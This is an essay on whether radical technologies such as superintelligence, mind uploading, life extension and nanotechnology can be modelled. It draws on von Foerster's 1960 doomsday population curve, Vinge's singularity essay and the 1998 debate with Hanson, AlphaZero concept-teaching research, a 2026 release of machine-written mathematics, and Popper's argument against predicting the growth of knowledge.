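# Whether radical new technologies can be modelled because they obey physical law

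## The question and what "modelable" means

Artificial intelligence, mind uploading, radical life extension and molecular nanotechnology could be transformative, meaning that they could change how people live, work or think at least as much as farming or industry did. As far as anyone knows, none of them would break a law of physics. Some writers on the future hold that anything that obeys physical law can be modelled, so people can study a world changed by these technologies before it arrives. Others hold that some changes are so new that no present model can describe what comes after them. Who is right depends largely on what one expects a model to do.

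Artificial intelligence means building machines that do work for which people need intelligence, such as proving theorems or writing programs. Such machines already exist, and the argument about unmodelable futures mostly concerns a further stage, superintelligence, a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means running a copy of a particular brain's workings on a computer. Nobody has done this with a human brain, but anyone who did could pause the copy, speed it up or duplicate it many times. Radical life extension means slowing or reversing ageing so much that people live for centuries in good health. It aims to stop the risk of death from rising with age, which ordinary medicine has not done. Molecular nanotechnology means manufacturing with molecule-sized machines that place atoms and small molecules according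 to a design. Living cells already assemble proteins with machinery of that size, and proponents hope to make a far wider range of products in a similar way.

### Three claims in one sentence

The argument "it obeys physical law, so we can model it" contains three claims. The first is that the technology obeys the same physical laws as everything else, whether or not anyone can calculate the result. The second is that a good model of its effects exists in principle. The third is that people can build that model now, with the knowledge, data and computers they have.

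"Modelable" needs a definition before anyone can argue about the second and third claims. A thing is modelable if someone can build a simpler description of it that answers some questions better than chance. The description must be simpler, so a second copy of the world doesn't count. It only has to answer some questions, so a model of a world without ageing can get the size of the population right and leave out marriage. Beating chance is often easy, which makes "nothing can be modelled" hard to defend but also lets people claim useless successes.

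In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) recommends a thought experiment by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that helps distinguish the claims. In it, Isaac Newton is brought to the present and handed an iPhone. The phone obeys physical law, and its engineers have good models of it. Newton could not build such a model, because he would have no concept of an electron or a program, but he could work out how fast the phone would fall if he dropped it. What can be modelled now therefore depends on who is modelling and what they want to know, so a single yes or no about "the future" leaves out both.

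Most parties to the dispute accept that the four technologies obey physical law. Even people who expect superhuman minds to do astonishing things generally expect those minds to stay within physics. The dispute is over the two claims about models, which face different objections. Chaos, for instance, challenges the claim that a good model exists even in principle, while Newton's trouble with the phone concerns whether we can model the technologies now.

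### A curve that went to infinity

People who doubt that anyone can model such a future often borrow the mathematical term "singularity", which means a point where a function has no finite or well-defined value. For example, 1/x has a singularity at x = 0.

A well-known case concerns world population. In November 1960 the Austrian American physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in the journal *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They started from the simplest equation for growth, in which the number of people added each year is the population N multiplied by a growth rate a. If a stays fixed, the population grows exponentially: it doubles at regular intervals and is finite at every date. Von Foerster's team supposed instead that people, because they can talk to one another and cooperate, cope with nature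 better the more of them there are. So they let the growth rate rise with the population, as a = a₀N^(1/k), and the solution of the equation then has the form N = K/(t₀ − t)^k. They fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before 2026.87. From 1960 the next doubling would take some 33 years, the one after it 17, then 8, then 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 67 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the implied doubling time at five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, uses the standard name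 for this, blow-up in finite time. For any later date the bracket is negative and the formula has no real value at all.

The exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error of five and a half years either way. The formula was a serious fit and is easy to check.

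| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | about 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | just under 8 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

The actual figure for 1960 comes from Gibbs, and the figure for 2000 comes from the statistics site GeoRank. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* notes that the United Nations dated the eight-billionth person to November 2022, so the 2020 population was a little below eight billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the UN projection for July 2026.

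The date has now passed, and the model failed, though it did well for a surprisingly long time. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and the cyberneticist Stuart Umpleby's online list of follow-up papers includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

The model's assumption that the growth rate would keep rising failed much earlier than its population totals did. In the formula, the growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which gives 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 3.7 per cent in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the real rate peaked in 1963 at over 2 per cent. That was three years after the 1960 article appeared, and by 2020 the rate was below 1 per cent. The totals still roughly matched the formula for another thirty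 years after the peak, partly because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula predicted and had put the population above the curve. Anyone judging the model by its fit alone would still have trusted it in 1990.

Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century* gives 2.3 births per woman worldwide, down from 3.3 in 1990, and reports a UN projection that the population will peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Cohen is right about the equation but a little hard on the article, which ended by urging that families be limited to just over two children. Its subtitle was also conditional, saying that the population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in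 the infinity. The mathematics was fine as a statement of what follows from a trend, but it was badly wrong as a forecast because nothing in it bore on whether the trend would last.

The same difference matters for the four technologies. A conditional model describes what would follow if a technology existed, without predicting whether or when it will. An economist could be right about what would happen to wages in a world of uploaded minds even if nobody ever uploads one.

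Demographers in the 1960s also had an objection that didn't depend on knowing how families would change. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* reports their point that the doubling time could get a lot shorter, but not shorter than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula's doubling time falls below nine months around the middle of 2025. From this limit alone, a reader in 1960 could have known that the curve would fail by then at the latest, but not that it would fail decades sooner or that falling birth rates would be the reason.

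### What physicists make of an infinity

Physicists often meet singularities in their equations but seldom believe they are real. Hut gives the example of the first planetary picture of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus. A quick calculation showed that such electrons would radiate away their energy and crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, reaching zero distance and infinite attraction. Physicists concluded that the picture was wrong, and over a few decades they worked out quantum theory, in which the infinity does not arise. Hut reads the "singularity" at the centre of a black hole in the same way, as shorthand for a core that general relativity cannot describe and that some later theory will. In his view, an infinity in the equations shows only that the theory has reached its limits. He thinks predictions of a technological singularity are wrong for the same reason.

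Hut's argument works well against anyone who takes a vertical line on a graph of progress literally, but less well against others. His technological example is Moore's law, the long run of doublings in the number of components on a chip. An exponential curve has no singularity, so in that case his argument is just the ordinary warning against extending a trend beyond the range where it holds. People who expect an unmodelable future also need not believe in anything infinite, and their claim is fairly close to "our theory has run out."

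The atom can be used to argue for either side. It always obeyed physical law, and a good model of it was always possible, which is encouraging for people who want to model strange things. But the physicists who drew the planetary picture could not have written that model, because it needed concepts that nobody had yet.

### The singularity in talk about technology

Writers on technology use "singularity" in senses far removed from division by zero. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, reporting from a conference held in Vienna on the day von Foerster had predicted for doomsday, uses the word both for his curve and for a point beyond which machines improve themselves faster and faster. The word has other senses too, and whether a singularity can be modelled depends on which one is meant.

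Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. According to an overview on the forum LessWrong, Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045.

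The event horizon school goes back to Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whom Yudkowsky credits with coining the term "singularity." Vinge used it to mean the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which older models of the future fail. The school's core claim is that smarter minds will make a future different in kind from anything gadgets could bring. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable.

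Yudkowsky places himself and the statistician I. J. Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, and technology that raises intelligence will speed up its own improvement. In the strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

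Yudkowsky complains that people mash the three together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Extending Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts the event horizon school, which holds that no such forecast is possible. It also contradicts the explosion school, which expects progress to leave the old curve once faster minds take over the research. So strong believers in accelerating change think people already have a working model, while strong believers in the event horizon think they cannot have one. The intelligence explosion is itself a model of how fast minds improve, but it hardly covers what they would then do.

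Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher on future technologies, divided the subject differently, in a scheme that the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in the 1990s. In what Sandberg called the transcension, people use augmentation or uploading to become something completely different and unknowable. The inflexion point is when an S-shaped curve of progress is at its steepest and begins to level off. The prediction horizon is the date after which people today cannot predict or understand much, because things have become too weird. Yudkowsky dismissed the inflexion point as a definition with no argument behind it. But it matters to modellers, because a trend near its steepest point can look, to people living through it, much like one heading to infinity.

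Sandberg thought the transcension was the most dangerous of his three ideas because discussions of it so often end with the claim that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might appeal to the will of God. Broderick added that a prediction horizon can look like a transcension from a distance, but only because of ignorance, and it does not imply that the laws of physics are rewritten.

More exactly, the prediction horizon is the time beyond which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guessing. It depends on the observer and the question, so two people can have different horizons for the same event. Von Foerster's formula predicted total population well for about three decades, but it passed its horizon sometime between then and 2020. By 2020 its forecast was some 19 billion too high, whereas assuming that the population would stay at its 1960 level would have given a figure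 about 5 billion too low.

Its makers could not have seen this in their own statistics. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have dated doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, Napoleon to within 30, and they to within about 10. The margins measured how precisely the data fixed the curve, but more data of the same kind could not settle whether it was the right curve.

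### The positions

Vinge held that minds greater than human would make the world after them unknowable. The strong form of this claim is that people can know nothing useful about that world, and the mild form is that it would be much harder to understand than earlier changes were. The philosopher Karl Popper argued, without appealing to superhuman minds, that nobody can predict today what people will only come to know tomorrow. Physicists who study ultimate limits answer that some things stay impossible for any technology, whoever designs it. Several theorists of artificial intelligence expect to foresee much of what a very capable agent will do from its goals, without following its reasoning. Students of chaos and of computational irreducibility warn that a system can obey simple laws and still behave in ways nobody can calculate in advance. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody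 can find its outcome faster than by running it step by step. Some philosophers of science think the dispute depends on what counts as understanding, because a person can grasp how a system behaves in outline without being able to forecast its details. The engineer K. Eric Drexler defends exploratory engineering, a method of using known physics to show that a machine could work before anyone can build it. Demographers and economists have already built conditional models of a world without ageing and of an economy of copied minds. Some observers of artificial intelligence deny that it breaks with the past, and expect the models that fitted earlier technologies to fit it too.

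## The claim that superhuman minds make the future unknowable

The best-known case for an unknowable future is Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), a short, informal essay he first presented at a NASA symposium that March. Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers or networks that "wake up", from very close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the brain. He thought people would then have to discard their old models of the world.

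### The wall in front of the novelists

According to Vinge, the problem was noticed early by writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. They used to set their wildest inventions millions of years in the future, but more and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was uncomfortably close. Galactic empires had once seemed possible only for a race beyond the human, and now even interplanetary ones did. A novelist can describe a spaceship without knowing how to build it, but to show the plans of a character far cleverer than any human, the novelist has to think of those plans.

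His main argument is a comparison with animals. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try out variations in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. In his view, machines that ran such trials much faster still would make our future as different from our past as we are from the lower animals. He wrote that he had only analogies to offer about what would happen a month or two after the event.

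Speed alone wouldn't make the future unknowable. Suppose a mind just like a person's ran a million times faster. It would live through about 19,000 years in a week of our time. We would have trouble keeping up, but our ideas about what people want and how they reason would still apply to it. Vinge called such a mind weakly superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would be better as well as faster, and he found it hard to say what that would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

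This distinction narrows his claim a good deal. In a 1998 mailing-list debate, from which fifteen posts survive (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge said that the most conservative form of mind uploading would give only weak superhumanity. The uploaded people would run faster, but their minds would not become much greater. He also agreed that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity, because the design problems would become so complex that progress levelled off. Very long life concerned him only after a few thousand years, when a mind that never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop, so an immortal would have to become something more than human. Of the four technologies in dispute, only artificial intelligence falls directly under the claim. The other three fall under it if they lead to minds of the strong kind. If they did not, the resulting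 world would, on Vinge's own account, be strange but open to study.

The essay does describe some features of strongly superhuman minds. They would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. People could copy and merge pieces of a self, and self-awareness would grow or shrink to fit the problem at hand. Vinge thought that even the ideas of good and evil would fit such a world badly, because we apply them to separate, lasting minds connected by low-bandwidth channels such as speech.

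Vinge had a better argument here than the one about animals. Nearly every model of society relies on counting people. Contracts depend on each signer still being one person next year, and elections depend on voters being unable to double their number overnight. If minds could merge and divide, those models would fail. But we can explain why they would fail, so we already know something about the world after the change, which Vinge said nobody could foresee.

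### What would fail if physics did not

The essay does not claim that physical law breaks down. Even its hope for immortality is limited to a life as long as we can make the universe last. In his 1998 replies to critics, Vinge said that his singularity did not imply that anything became infinite. He had borrowed the word for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. After the physicist Michael Nielsen pointed to limits that would bind any mind, Vinge accepted that some clear goals would stay out of reach. He added that some barriers we regard as immutable might turn out to be misconceptions, but that would mean only that we had misunderstood the laws.

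Yudkowsky went further in 1998. He argued that our default assumptions about the future summarise what we have observed, which results from evolution, the large-scale laws of physics or game theory as mortals play it, and that none of these would survive superintelligence. In his example from physics, a basketball in flight follows a simple curve but uses an immense number of particles that could have been computing something. A superintelligence would take the ball apart for computing power and, if it still wanted a basketball, simulate one with a tiny part of that power. On game theory, he asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent.

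The particles of the dismantled ball would still obey quantum mechanics, and the argument depends on their doing so. A familiar arrangement of matter would disappear, along with rules of thumb such as "a thrown ball comes down". The argument is also a rather bold forecast, since it assumes that a superintelligence would hate waste and would turn matter into computers. Anyone who accepted it would know something major about the world afterwards. The questions about game theory were fair, but he left them open, and game theory is a part of our old models that would still be useful in a world with several agents and a finite amount of matter.

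### The debate of 1998

Yudkowsky wrote this for a debate that the economist Robin Hanson organised. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people discussing the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he invited 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. From 6 to 20 September 1998, anyone could join the discussion on Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped that technology would transform human life.

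Hanson had also invited Drexler, Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them commented. Most of the thirteen who did were science-fiction writers and futurists who already took superhuman minds seriously. Vinge noted that critics in his experience mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, while this group largely accepted that it was possible and objected to his claim that the future would be "unknowable".

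The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means both that we know little about the world after superintelligence and that nobody can find out more. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the change go well, because they couldn't anticipate the effects of any present action.

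Bostrom's objection concerns what follows from believing the claim, so it cannot prove the claim false. The future could be unknowable and therefore impossible to steer. But the objection does apply to Vinge, who wanted to steer it. In his 1993 essay, he compares humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who can set the initial conditions and perhaps make the outcome less hostile, but is unsure which nudge would be right. Anyone who has even a poor reason to prefer one nudge to another already has some model of what comes after.

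Hanson disputed Vinge's frequent claim that superhumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. The comparison assumes that any creature is incomprehensible to those somewhat less intelligent than it. Hanson argued that theories of language, logic and computation instead suggest one sharp division, between systems that can express a very wide range of claims and work out what follows from them, and systems restricted to particular skills. He said goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they have no abstract understanding of anything, whereas people have general language and sciences of the mind that already cover many kinds of mind besides their own. He allowed that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason why people could not develop them or have someone explain them. He also pointed out that groups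 of people already understand things that no single member does.

*Incomprehensible Minds*, a post from the same period, describes what the opposite view, that superhuman minds are beyond our understanding, would require. Researchers in the sciences of mind complain that each generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. On this view, they do so because human minds cannot grasp the concepts that really matter. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence for it.

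Hanson's reply seems right about goldfish but is less secure about humans, because it assumes that there is no further division above the one between restricted and general minds. A goldfish cannot suspect that language exists, and if there were a second division above ours, we might be in the same position. Even so, animals are not quite as helpless as this comparison suggests. Hal Finney, a regular on the list, remarked that butterflies predict humans well enough to stay out of reach.

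### What each side gave up

Vinge admitted to Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against him. His intuition still favoured the strong form of the claim, that nothing useful can be known, but over the previous five or ten years a more level-headed view of superhumans had come to seem more plausible to him. On this view, the self-aware part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in their mind, and a superhuman might have the same structure. Its top-level decision-maker could be not much deeper than a human being but draw on unconscious processes far more complicated than ours. From outside, it would look like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

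That gives a modeller more to work with than the goldfish does, though perhaps less than it seems, because we might understand the creature's motives well and still have no idea what its intuition would come up with next.

Vinge defended the mild form of the claim as still very credible. He said superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In a 19 September post that Finney and colleagues collect, he explained why he would not replace "singularity" with the softer word "horizon". The human mind was flexible enough to accommodate past horizons, but he expected this change to be more like the gap between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests a traveller who stays the same person on the way, and he wasn't sure that anyone would. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which one could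 describe as enhancing the embryo, though it would be odd to do so. He agreed, though, that a person who became greater than human would see the change as a horizon.

Ten years later, Vinge had moved back towards the strong form of the claim, if he had ever left it. In a 2008 interview that Orban published as *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he described himself as more convinced than most people that nobody can foresee what comes after the event, and he repeated his goldfish comparison.

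Hanson made concessions too. In *Singularity*, dated 7 September, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He found the milder wording hard to object to, and he granted that later technology might allow styles of thought radically different from ours. He also accepted that it is very hard to picture what our descendants will be like if they survive and keep improving their technology for a billion years.

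The remaining disagreement was about time. Vinge thought that a change most people would accept as possible over a billion years could happen within a few years. Hanson took the reasoning to be that progress speeds up when the processors behind it speed up, and offered two facts against it. Progress accelerated enormously over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although human brains ran at the same speed throughout. Computers became vastly faster over the last century, but progress did not accelerate much. Finney replied that computers might not have been powerful enough yet to make a difference.

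By 16 September Hanson had lost patience, and in a second post, also called *Singularity* (Hanson, 1998), he complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson objected that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast these changes would come, but did not include them in his concept and would not defend them. The complaint is fair. The mild form of the claim is hard to deny partly because it gives so little detail about how much less understandable the future would be, or in which respects.

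Whether people can model such a world depends partly on how quickly it arrives. If the change takes centuries, each generation can rebuild its models from a nearer starting point, and none need face a future it cannot model. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, argued that the people at the cutting edge would revise their ideas throughout the change and had no obvious reason to stop understanding it. If the change takes a month, nobody has time for that. The claim that the human mind cannot foresee such a future therefore depends partly on a forecast of how fast events will move, a forecast that Vinge declined to argue for.

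### Could a patient person follow anything?

Hanson claimed only that people can understand a good deal about minds smarter than their own. Some writers go further and argue that people could in principle follow any explanation that any mind might give. They base this argument on the idea of Turing completeness from computer science. A computer is Turing complete if it can perform a few basic operations that together let it do any calculation that any other computer can do. Turing-complete computers may differ in speed and memory, but they can all do the same kinds of calculation.

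In *interview with greg egan* (2009), the Australian novelist Greg Egan compares minds to computers. He says his 1988 Amiga 500 could be programmed to do anything his 2008 iMac did, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects that something similar is true of minds and what they can understand. Aliens a billion years older than us would know a great deal that we don't, but he thinks we could come to grips with it given enough patience and a very large notebook.

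Sullivan had made much the same case in 1998. He wrote that a superhuman might find our most advanced theorems as obvious as we find the counting numbers, and could explore further from there more quickly. But he expected a broad-minded human with time and data to be able to understand its discoveries. He compared the difference to that between an old computer and a new one. He thought it was a matter of faith to believe that a superhuman would differ from us in kind, as any computer differs from a wristwatch, though he admitted that if he was wrong he might never know it. The physicist David Deutsch gave the view its best-known name in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he calls people "universal explainers". He holds that another intelligence could surpass us only in speed and memory, and that people can add to both with machines.

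The weak step in the argument is from calculating to understanding. Computer scientists have proved that a row of black and white cells, each changing colour by a simple rule that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, can be Turing complete, and nobody thinks that the row understands what it computes. A person could likewise work through a superhuman argument by following instructions line by line, get every step right and have no idea what it was about. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980, using the example of someone who answers questions in Chinese by applying rules for shuffling symbols. So the theorem about computers does not settle what people can understand. The support for Egan and Deutsch comes from the record of people inventing new concepts when the old ones failed, as physicists did when the planetary picture of the atom collapsed.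 That record is good, but it can only include the cases in which people succeeded.

Time and memory also limit what people can understand in practice, even if they could understand it in principle. If a mind thinks a million times faster than we do, an argument it runs through in one minute would take a person nearly two years without sleep. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.2 billion words in fifty years, so no individual could read an explanation longer than that, let alone hold its parts together. A large team could divide it up. Sullivan mentions hearing that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, and the aircraft still flies. But if an explanation took a team a thousand years to work through, the answer would come too late to be useful for planning.

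The philosopher Colin McGinn denies that time and memory are the only limits on what we can understand. In a 1989 paper, he calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that property. Rats cannot grasp some things that monkeys can, nor monkeys some things that we can, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be free of such limits. For example, he thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but that we are unable to understand what that property is. If he is right, something can obey physical law and still be permanently beyond our understanding, so obeying physical law does not guarantee that we can model it.

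Nobody has found a way to test McGinn's view, because whether a problem is closed to us or merely very hard, people try for a long time and fail. The view also supports the strong unknowability claim less than it first appears to, because people who cannot grasp one explanation may still be able to answer many other questions about the same thing. Even if nobody can understand how a brain produces pain, anybody can predict that a person in pain will want it to stop.

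Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 and 97 do. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, finding the answer can be beyond every computer on Earth, while checking it is still easy. So people might be able to use what a superior mind finds even if they could never have found it themselves. Machines that outperform people in narrow fields now provide some evidence about whether people can use such discoveries and whether they can also learn from them.

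### Teaching grandmasters what a machine knows

DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays far better than any human. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) investigates whether AlphaZero has learned things about chess that people don't know, and whether people could learn them.

They began by looking for concepts inside AlphaZero, which chooses moves using a neural network that assesses positions and a search that looks ahead through sequences of moves. The network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, which they wrote as a vector v. To find one, they minimised ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, subject to conditions that made v fit the concept. This pushes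 most entries to zero, so v leaves out whatever the concept doesn't need. Because they used both the network and the search, they could find concepts that lie behind a whole plan as well as those visible in a single position.

They then filtered the concepts strictly. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games and missing from human ones, which they judged by comparing how the network represented the two sets of games. A second program with no prior knowledge of the concept also had to be able to learn it and use it on a task. They made chess puzzles from the concepts that passed. Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to find the right moves, studied AlphaZero's choices in example positions, and then tried again.

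All four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. In one position, most players would continue attacking on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. They suspect that human players, unlike AlphaZero, have fixed habits about which ideas apply in which positions.

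This supports Hanson and Sullivan up to a point. A machine that nobody can beat had knowledge that nobody had taught it, and people could learn at least some of it. But the researchers selected concepts that could be taught, so the study doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be hard to teach. Their method would also miss any concept that the network does not store as a direction. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with that sort of puzzle. The players were also among the best in the world, and the game has only a few pages of rules. The researchers think that teaching people what machines know may generally require new language. They managed without it by relying on champions' ability to generalise from examples, and an ordinary player might have learned very little from the same examples.

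### Proofs that arrive before anyone understands them

A larger case came from mathematics on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The model therefore failed on most of the problems it tried, or produced nothing that OpenAI thought worth publishing, and it is hardly the strongly superhuman mind that Vinge meant. But if the claims hold, it took only weeks to find results that had eluded specialists for decades.

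Many of the proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. A proof that passes is correct, whether or not any person has understood it. But someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the original problem, and in the assessment by Leech and colleagues, nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. Also, only 42 per cent of the results had a complete Lean proof.

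The rest depend on human readers, and OpenAI soon had to make corrections. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October after it found a sign error that invalidated the argument of one and affected two related ones. It revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues reasonably regard repairs as normal in advanced mathematics. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings, and notes that experts usually take months or years to accept a major result.

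The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis says that their real parts are all exactly 1/2. Earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing region at the edge of the strip. The model's 199-page paper proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. There is a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so it is unlikely to mean something other than the claimed result.

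The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, says nobody imagined that anyone would prove this without also proving the full hypothesis. Yet the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison work together. So a result that no human had managed to find, or even expected, seems to rest largely on ideas that humans already had. The grandmasters found something similar in AlphaZero's plans. This suggests that people's failure to find an idea is poor evidence that they couldn't follow it. Four other papers in the release cite the result, and mathematicians have begun to build on it.

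Other papers in the release have had a worse reception. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Mint reports wider doubt about whether the proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops on understanding the major results, and, according to Free Press Journal, people edited the zeta paper to make it more readable.

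An unreadable proof might contain ideas that people cannot grasp, or it might just be badly written. Bad writing is the more likely explanation for now, because human mathematicians also write unreadable proofs, which their colleagues can usually rewrite. A few years of workshops would test the universality argument. If some machine-checked proofs still made no sense to anyone after experts had worked on them, McGinn's idea of closure would seem much stronger than it does now.

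Even people who are content to use results they don't understand can't always check them. OpenAI claims in one of its papers that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody has confirmed. A reader can accept all three on trust or wait for someone to check them. In mathematics that wait does end, because a finished proof can always be checked with a program called Lean. No program can check in the same way a superintelligence's claim that a new kind of government would leave people better off. People would need to understand the reasons, trust whoever gave them, or try the new government.

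## The claim that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Vinge's argument depends on minds greater than human. In the 1950s the Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper published one that would hold even if such minds were never built. He argued that what people learn changes how they live, and that they cannot know beforehand what they will learn.

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws which people can discover and use to foretell its next stages. His main example was Marxism, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* he had briefly been a Marxist himself in Vienna in 1919. In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, he wrote that the book showed historicism to be a poor method but did not refute it, and that he had since found a refutation. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives his outline,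 which has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no scientific theory of historical development that would support such predictions.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

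Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge influences history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to end in mass starvation but could not have known what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. The controversial claim is that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself. If knowledge really grows, he wrote, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one elsewhere.

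In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates the idea with an example he credits to Popper. Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. He describes, with difficulty, a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concludes that nobody can predict a radically new concept, since the prediction would have to contain the concept, and describing an invention in that much detail is already inventing it.

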